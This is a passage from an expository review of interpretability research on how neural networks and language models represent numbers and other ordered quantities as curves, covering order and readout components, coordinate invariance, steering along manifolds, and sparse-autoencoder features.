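If comparison needs only one direction, the rest of the curve may serve another purpose. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (Hindupur, Fel and Ba, 2026) investigates this in a network small enough to analyse mathematically. The network takes 100 numbers between 1 and 1,000 and outputs the largest so far at each position. Its single attention layer has fixed weights, so the attention score between two tokens is proportional to the dot product of their embeddings. Training changes only the embeddings E_i and the output weights U_j. The embeddings must therefore let attention select the largest number and let the output layer identify it.

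Placing the embeddings on a ray from the origin is enough for selecting the maximum. If E_i = a_i p, where p is a fixed direction and a_i is positive and rises with i, then the score between numbers q and m is proportional to a_q a_m, so larger numbers always score higher. The paper proves that this arrangement allows the shortest embeddings for given margins between neighbouring numbers. But the output layer cannot identify numbers on a ray. The logit of candidate j is a_i (p · U_j), and changing a_i multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so the same candidate always has the highest logit.

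The embeddings need another component, but it doesn't have to bend. A straight line that misses the origin can do both jobs:

```
E_i = (a_i, 1),   U_j = (2a_j, −a_j²)

logit(j) = 2a_i a_j − a_j²
         = a_i² − (a_i − a_j)²
```

With a_i = i, the number 2 gives candidates 1, 2 and 3 the logits 3, 4 and 3, so the right one wins.

The trained networks learned to embed the numbers along a curve. One direction holds about 70% of the embeddings' variance, and the numbers lie along it almost perfectly in order. This order component accounts for nearly all the variation in the attention scores. The remaining dimensions, which the paper calls the readout component, also contain a curve and account for the match between each number's embedding and its own output weights.

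Swapping the components separately tests this division. Take the sequence 1, 300, 200, 400, and replace one component of the embedding of 300 with that of 500. If the order component changes, the token should compete like a 500 but keep its name, so the network should go on answering 300 after the 400 arrives. If the readout component changes, the network should answer 500 until the 400 arrives and then switch to 400. The table shows how often each swap had each effect, at the positions where that effect could appear:

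| Component swapped | Token competes as the new number | Network gives the new number's name |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 40% | under 1% |
| Readout | under 3% | 92% |
| Both | nearly always | nearly always |

The 40% is due more to soft attention than to a failure to change the order. When the competing number was close, the altered token usually had the highest attention score, but the network spread its attention too widely for that token to determine the output. In another test, the researchers gave a token that was too small to be selected the order component of a larger number, and the network output that token in 87% of cases. Swaps along other single directions had no effect, but they were also much smaller, so this control does not fully separate the effect of direction from that of size.

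A linear regression predicted the number from the embeddings with an R² of 0.981, but its direction was about 78 degrees away from the order direction, which attention uses. A researcher who relied on the regression would have missed the order direction.

The two components also interfere with each other. The readout component contributes to the attention scores and biases each number's token towards attending to itself. This matters when the smaller number comes last, because its token must then attend more to the earlier, larger number than to itself. For neighbouring numbers in that order, such as 301 followed by 300, accuracy was 56%, compared with 97% in the opposite order.

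### What an intervention has to preserve

Hindupur, Fel and Ba contrast two views of a curved representation. In the "crystal" view, the curve is a single object, and an intervention should keep activations on it. In the "clay" view, different components of the shape serve different operations, and an intervention can change one component without preserving the rest. They argue that the geometry an intervention must preserve depends on the computation it targets. For example, a token with the order component of 500 and the identity component of 300 corresponds to no number on the curve, but the network handles it largely as predicted. In Haiku's line-breaking, by contrast, attention matches one curve against another, and flattening the curves would remove the peak that the match depends on.

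The evidence for the clay view is strong but limited to the small network. That network's attention weights are fixed, so its embeddings have to serve both operations directly, whereas an ordinary attention head can learn query and key weights that pick out the order direction and ignore everything else. The Qwen results fit the same division, since patching the plane changes the comparison without mixing up the digits, but they do not include the reverse experiment of changing a number's identity while leaving its size alone. Another useful test would be to swap the coordinate along u in an addition problem. If the clay view holds for Qwen, the swap should disturb the sum much less than it disturbs a comparison.

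### Why the curve bends at all

One component may need the bends in a curve that another ignores. Feucht and colleagues traced base-10 addition in Llama, which uses circles that a single direction for size could not replace. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that moving activations along curves for colour and temperature changed a model's descriptions smoothly, so later components respond to positions along those curves. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) found that Qwen2.5-Math separates odd from even numbers along a direction 88.8 degrees from the one for size. With both directions included, the numbers from 1 to 9 follow a zigzag instead of a line. The angle means little, because unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The study also did not test whether the model uses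 either direction.

Prieto and colleagues provide better evidence that a task can create a shape. They trained one network on modular addition and another to predict the relative positions of pairs of American cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair appeared only once, so no two numbers or cities occurred together more often than others. The embeddings still contained circles for the numbers and a map of the cities. Keeping only the directions that contained these shapes left accuracy at 94.0% for addition and 93.2% for the cities, while removing them reduced it to 3.1% and 22.4%.

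However, the requirements of the component that reads the curve do not fully explain why the running-maximum network learns one. When Hindupur, Fel and Ba replaced the network's output layer with one that can identify numbers represented along a ray, the network no longer needed a separate readout component, but it learned much the same curve. Replacing dot-product attention with distance-based attention had a larger effect. The order direction disappeared, and the direction with the most variance accounted for only 2.7% of the total.

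Another explanation is that the statistics of text produce the curves. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, analysed word embeddings, which depend only on how often words occur near each other. Suppose that this association depends only on how far apart two months are in the year. They prove that the embeddings' principal components must then be sine and cosine waves. If the association also decays exponentially with distance, wave n has an amplitude proportional to

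```
1 / √(1 + σ²π²n²)
```

where σ is the distance over which the association decays, in units of half a year. For σ = 1, the wave that repeats twice a year is about half as large as the annual one, and the wave that repeats three times is about a third as large. A plot of the first two components therefore shows a circle, and further components add ripples. For quantities that do not wrap round, such as historical years, the same reasoning gives an open, rippled curve.

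These predictions matched the shapes in word embeddings and in language models. Deleting every co-occurrence of one month with another did not remove the circle of months, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season and provide enough information to put the months in order. But the proofs cover only word embeddings, and co-occurrence statistics cannot be the only cause of curvature. The running-maximum network's embeddings curved even though its input numbers were drawn independently and at random, so that no number appeared more often with its neighbours than with other numbers.

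How often numbers appear in text may explain the spacing of their representations along the curve better than it explains the curve's bends. Cacioli found roughly logarithmic spacing in Llama, Mistral and the same Qwen model that Hindupur and colleagues studied. Cacioli also found that larger integers are steadily rarer in web text. A system with limited capacity should give common values more room, which would produce this spacing. This evidence is only correlational, because Cacioli did not train models on text with different number frequencies.

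Not every representation of number forms an ordered curve. Bassi and Tomar grouped numbers from web text by order of magnitude. In all three of their models, four or five directions were needed to capture 90% of the variance in the group averages, and the averages did not appear in a clear order. Linear regression could still partly predict the magnitude.

Packing many values into few dimensions can also bend a curve. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. The points settled into a rippled loop. In three dimensions, they formed a curve like the seam of a baseball, similar to shapes other researchers had found for colours and dates. The simulation had no text or task, so it shows that packing alone can produce these shapes, but not that it produced them in a language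 model.

Changing a network's size tests this explanation more directly. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, on records of which words occur together. Autoencoders with a small compressed layer arranged the months in a circle. As that layer grew, the vectors for the months became perpendicular and the circle disappeared, while Roman numerals kept an ordered shape at larger sizes. The word statistics determine the order of the months, but the circle appears only when the layer is small. The running-maximum network also has to fit 1,000 numbers into 128 dimensions, and training it at several widths would show whether this packing causes its curve.

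## What shows that a component uses the shape

Haiku's line breaking, Llama's addition and Qwen's comparisons all start from curved representations of numbers, but the readers do different things with them. To explain one of these computations, researchers have to connect the shape to a reader's output. Such an explanation needs five parts:

| Part of the explanation | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
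| Which differences between points change the reader's output | Qwen's comparison depends on position along one direction, as Hindupur and colleagues found, and ignores most of the curve |
| The operation | Clock and pizza networks start from the same circles and give the same answers |
| The weights that perform it | The logits of one pizza network fitted the clock formula, and only its weights and neurons revealed the averaging |
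| Inputs on which it should fail | With one circle left, Model A fails for numbers on opposite sides and Model B does not |
| An intervention with a predicted effect | Moving "six months after August" into an addition problem gives 14, not 2 |

A single experiment rarely supplies more than one or two of these kinds of evidence. Patching can show that the output depends on a subspace without showing which weights read it, and a formula that fits the weights may describe a path that the model hardly uses.

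### The same function with a different shape

A shape in a hidden layer can change without affecting the output. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) list changes to the weights of networks with one hidden layer that preserve the output for every input. They prove that these changes affect the hidden activations only by scaling, duplicating or adding features, or by reversing these steps.

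A small ReLU layer that reads the weekday circle illustrates all three. Let (x, y) be a day's point, and let two neurons compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), each with an output weight of 1. The network's output is then |x|. For Tuesday, where x is 0.623 and y is 0.782, the three changes have these effects:

| Change | Hidden activations for Tuesday | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.623, 0) | 0.623 |
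| Scaling: triple the first neuron's input weight and divide its output weight by 3 | (1.87, 0) | 0.623 |
| Duplication: use two copies of the first neuron, each with output weight 1/2 | (0.623, 0.623, 0) | 0.623 |
| Addition: include max(0, y) and max(0, −y), with output weights of 0 | (0.623, 0, 0.782, 0) | 0.623 |

Before the addition, Tuesday and Sunday have identical hidden activations. Afterwards, all seven days are distinct and lie in order around a loop, which a PCA plot would show as a ring. But the output is still |x|, so nothing reads what was added.

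Theiss and colleagues split the similarities between activations into an essential part, from features that the output needs, and an auxiliary part, from features like the two added neurons. They demonstrate the difference on XOR, which tests whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. Training two-neuron networks from random starting weights gave six solutions in two families. They took a solution from one family and added a neuron from the other, without letting it affect the output, then duplicated and enlarged that neuron. The network still computed the same function, but the similarities between its activations now closely matched those of a network from the other family, which computes a different function.

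Wider networks permit more variation of this kind, up to a limit that doesn't depend on the function. If the inputs span enough dimensions (six for seven inputs), the pattern of similarities can come arbitrarily close to any chosen pattern or its opposite. For seven inputs, 20 neurons beyond the minimum are enough. Seven points on a flat circle don't span enough dimensions, but seven separately learned embeddings in a wide network usually would.

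Geometry is evidence about function when something favours small weights. In the example, the squares of the original weights sum to 4. Scaling the first neuron raises the sum to 11.1, and adding the two unused neurons instead raises it to 6. Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the version with the smallest sum has no auxiliary features and weights every remaining feature by its contribution to the output. Under one further condition, which all six XOR solutions meet, this version has a unique geometry at every width.

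Weight decay penalises this same total, so it pushes networks towards that version, but training may not reach it. Ablation is a more direct check, because deleting the two unused neurons would change nothing. The theorems cover only one hidden layer, and the researchers do not claim to list every change that preserves a network's function.

### Which properties survive a change of coordinates

Similarly, Yao and colleagues point out that multiplying an attention head's W_Q by any invertible matrix and its W_K by the transpose of that matrix's inverse leaves every attention score unchanged. For example, suppose the matrix stretches the first coordinate of every query tenfold. The queries (1, 1) and (1, −1), which were at right angles, become (10, 1) and (10, −1), which are 11.4 degrees apart. The first coordinate of every key shrinks tenfold, so all the dot products stay the same. A circle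 of queries could therefore become a thin ellipse while the head attends exactly as before.

RoPE allows fewer such changes, but the queries in a pair of dimensions can still be scaled up while the keys are scaled down to match. Bassi and Tomar's twist score uses distances between queries, so this rescaling could alter the score without altering the computation, unless the model also normalises its queries and keys. The dot product of query and key is safer evidence because the rescaling doesn't change it. For a given line width, a boundary head's attention score would peak at the same character count before and after the rescaling.

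Yao and colleagues therefore propose that a claim about a representation should specify four things:

- the transformations that count as a mere change of description
- the kind of object, such as a direction or a plane
- the procedure that finds the object
- the property claimed for it

The claim has to remain true under all the listed transformations, and the list must include every change that the architecture makes irrelevant. In the weekday ring, the days still lie in a plane, in order around a closed curve, after any invertible linear map. Neighbouring days stay 51.4 degrees apart only if the map preserves angles, and the circle keeps its radius only if the map also preserves lengths.

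By the same reasoning, probes differ from steering vectors, although both are lists of numbers of the same length. If the activations in one coordinate grow tenfold, the steering vector's entry there must grow tenfold to have the same effect, while the probe's weight must shrink tenfold to give the same reading. The effect of pushing activations along a probe's weights therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of units. This may partly explain why Feucht and colleagues had to place points ten times as far from the centre as normal when they used probes to steer sums.

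Yao and colleagues argue that the angles in a trained network belong to its particular weights, not to the function those weights compute, so anyone who wants to generalise from them should show that the same geometry recurs across training runs. They accept the point, raised as an objection, that training produces one particular set of weights and its angles are therefore facts about the network people actually use. They also concede that their standard would narrow some published conclusions.

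*Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (2026) starts from changes in the input instead of changes in the coordinates. Let τ be a change such as "one day later", and let ψ(s) be the features for input s. The features carry this change if one map ρ(τ) works for every input:

```
ρ(τ) ψ(s) = ψ(τs)
```

On the weekday circle, ρ(τ) is a rotation by 51.4 degrees, which takes each day to the next. No such map exists for a neuron that reads only the first coordinate, because its value for one day does not determine its value for the next. The neuron gives 0.623 for both Tuesday and Sunday, but −0.223 for Wednesday and 1 for Monday.

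Some changes, such as moving seven days ahead on the weekday circle, have no effect on any of the features. The paper calls the set of these changes the kernel. The kernel defines exactly which differences a representation discards, and it distinguishes clock networks from pizza networks. Raising a by one and lowering b by one does not move the point that represents their sum in an ideal clock network. In a pizza network, the same change preserves the point's angle but alters its distance from the centre, so the change is not in the kernel.

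The paper also distinguishes the structure in features from an observer's ability to use it. GPT-2's weekday circle contains the step from each day to the next, yet the model does little better than guessing on weekday questions. Specifying the transformations therefore shows which computations a representation makes possible, but not whether any component performs them.

### Steering along the curve

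Steering changes activations while the model runs, so it can test whether later layers respond to a curve. The usual method moves an activation in a straight line. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares this with moving the activation along the curve.

Researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B questions whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages, such as "What is four letters after M?" For each answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28, then fitted a smooth curve through these averages. They fitted a second curve through the model's average output probabilities. Distances along the two curves agreed closely, with correlations of 0.89 for months and at least 0.99 for the other tasks. Straight-line distances between activations agreed less well with distances along the output curve, with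 correlations of 0.36 to 0.89.

The team then moved activations from each answer to every other one in 50 steps. At each step, they measured how far the model's output probabilities were from the nearest point on the output curve, using a distance that is zero for identical distributions. The second and third columns of the table give the accumulated distance, where lower values mean that the outputs stayed closer to those the model normally produces:

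| Task | Outputs, steering along curve | Outputs, steering in straight line | Fit of recovered path (R²) | Fit of straight line (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Steering along the curve moved probability through neighbouring answers in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Straight-line steering often made probability jump between distant answers, and sometimes made an unrelated word more likely than any weekday or month.

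The last two columns come from the reverse experiment, in which the researchers started with a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. The recovered path followed the activation curve better than a straight line did, though only moderately well for ages. This is stronger evidence that the later layers respond to the curve, because the search tried only to match the outputs. But the search was confined to the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most, which gave the curve some advantage.

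Even a very simple component could produce the jumps. Suppose the months lie on a circle and it scores each one with a dot product, as in the last step of the clock algorithm. January and July are opposite each other, so a straight line between them passes through the centre. Along that line, January scores highest up to the midpoint and July scores highest after it, so the top month jumps from one to the other. Along the circle, each month from February to June scores highest in turn.

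The experiment therefore shows that late layers respond to position on the curve, but not how the model reached that position. Layer 28 is near the end of a 32-layer model, well after the layer where Feucht and colleagues found much of the addition. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they steered only the final output and left intermediate steps to future work.

Unnatural outputs also don't prove that an intervention missed the mechanism. If part of a network uses only one component of a shape, as attention does in the small running-maximum network, a good test may have to move the activation off the curve.

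Wurgaft and colleagues obtained similar results with surfaces. They assigned arbitrary words to the points of a 5-by-5 grid and prompted the model with a random walk between neighbouring points. Steering along one axis of the fitted surface changed the horizontal position while leaving the vertical position largely unchanged.

They also trained a network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Steering in a straight line produced frames with a blurred or ambiguous car, while steering along the curve moved the car smoothly uphill. These frames are better evidence than the reported correlation of 0.99 between distances on the activation and output curves, because they calculated the "output" probabilities from distances between the same activations.

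Two other studies found an advantage for steering along curved paths. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), the target was a whole probability distribution, with a mean between 300 and 700 and a standard deviation of 100. Straight-line steering pushed the predictions far from any such distribution, while steering along the curve kept them much closer. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that curved paths gave better control of traits such as power-seeking in small Llama and Phi models.

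Raval and colleagues also varied the curvature of artificial data. Curved steering had the greatest advantage at the highest curvature, where straight-line steering strayed about three times as far from the data. No network reads these points, so this test shows only that a curved path fits curved data better than a straight one.

### Sparse features or curves

Sparse autoencoders and similar methods represent an activation as a sum of a few learned features. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten such features represent the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and the ranges overlap. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths indicate where the count falls between them. Adding up the ten features reproduces the curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

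The two descriptions therefore largely agree about the representation, but they describe the boundary head that reads it in different ways. In terms of features, the head is a table of interactions. One entry links "the current count is 35 to 50" with "the previous line was 40 to 60 characters long". If ten features covered the count and ten covered the line width, the table would have 100 entries. In terms of curves, the head slides one curve along the other by a fixed offset.

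The curve makes some predictions easier to see than the table does, such as the need for more than one boundary head. But the features capture details that are lost in the average curve. For example, some count features respond mainly on long lines, and others mainly near the end of a line. The model's plan to write "aluminum" also appears as a feature, and nobody has described a curve for it.

Researchers can use an algorithm to find features without knowing what to look for, but this breaks the computation into many pieces, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". Describing a curve takes researchers much more time, and they need to know which quantity varies along it. The team found the curves through the features. They had first tried to work without features but made little progress. They had not yet separated the line width from the character count, and they did not expect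 to find the width only at newline tokens.

A list of features also doesn't show what each one does to the output. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature from Gemma-2-2B in up to 64 contexts, recorded how all the logits changed, and classified the shape of these changes. If a feature always pushed the logits in one direction, the changes would lie along a single ray.

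Such rays were rare. For the task of naming a city's country, 10,632 features from three sparse autoencoders had enough data to classify. Only 25 of them gave a ray, while about 19% gave some other low-dimensional pattern. The researchers also selected features that were active in nearly all examples of tasks such as copying a word or applying a rule given in the prompt. They made 239 selections, counting some features more than once. Of these, three gave rays, three gave other low-dimensional patterns, 74 were diffuse, and 159 fitted none of the categories.

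The features without a stable direction still affected accuracy. In one task, the model had to output the label that the prompt attached to certain words. Removing nine such features together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. Hoang and colleagues explain that a feature used for copying has to support different words in different prompts, so its effect on the logits changes with the word.

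The effect on the next component that reads the representation may still be orderly. In Haiku, a feature for eight remaining characters should favour a line break when the next word is "aluminum" but not when it is "tin". Its effect on the logits would vary with the next word, even if its effect on the neurons that compare the remaining space with the word's length were perfectly regular. Hoang and colleagues measured only the logits and suggest repeating the analysis layer by layer.

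*Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combines the two descriptions. An ordinary sparse autoencoder may need separate features for the same object at every orientation in an image. The paper instead assumes that one matrix ρ(g) describes what an input transformation g, such as a rotation, does to all the activations:

```
ψ(gx) ≈ ρ(g) Σ_i z_i(x) D_i
```

Here D_i is a feature's direction and z_i(x) is its strength in the original image x. One set of features then works for every orientation. But this method also requires some knowledge of what varies, because researchers have to choose the transformations in advance.

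Whether a curve or a list of features is the better description depends on the component that reads the representation. If the component applies one rule to all the values, as a boundary head does with its offset, the curve is shorter and predicts more. A list of features loses nothing if the component treats each value separately. Llama may do this when it converts August to 8, and its weekday ring seems to consist of seven separate states.

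A test on unseen values could help decide between the two descriptions. Researchers could estimate a boundary head's offset using only line widths from 40 to 80 characters, then predict where its attention will peak at a width of 120. The curve description yields a definite prediction, while a table of interactions between features for the shorter widths yields none.
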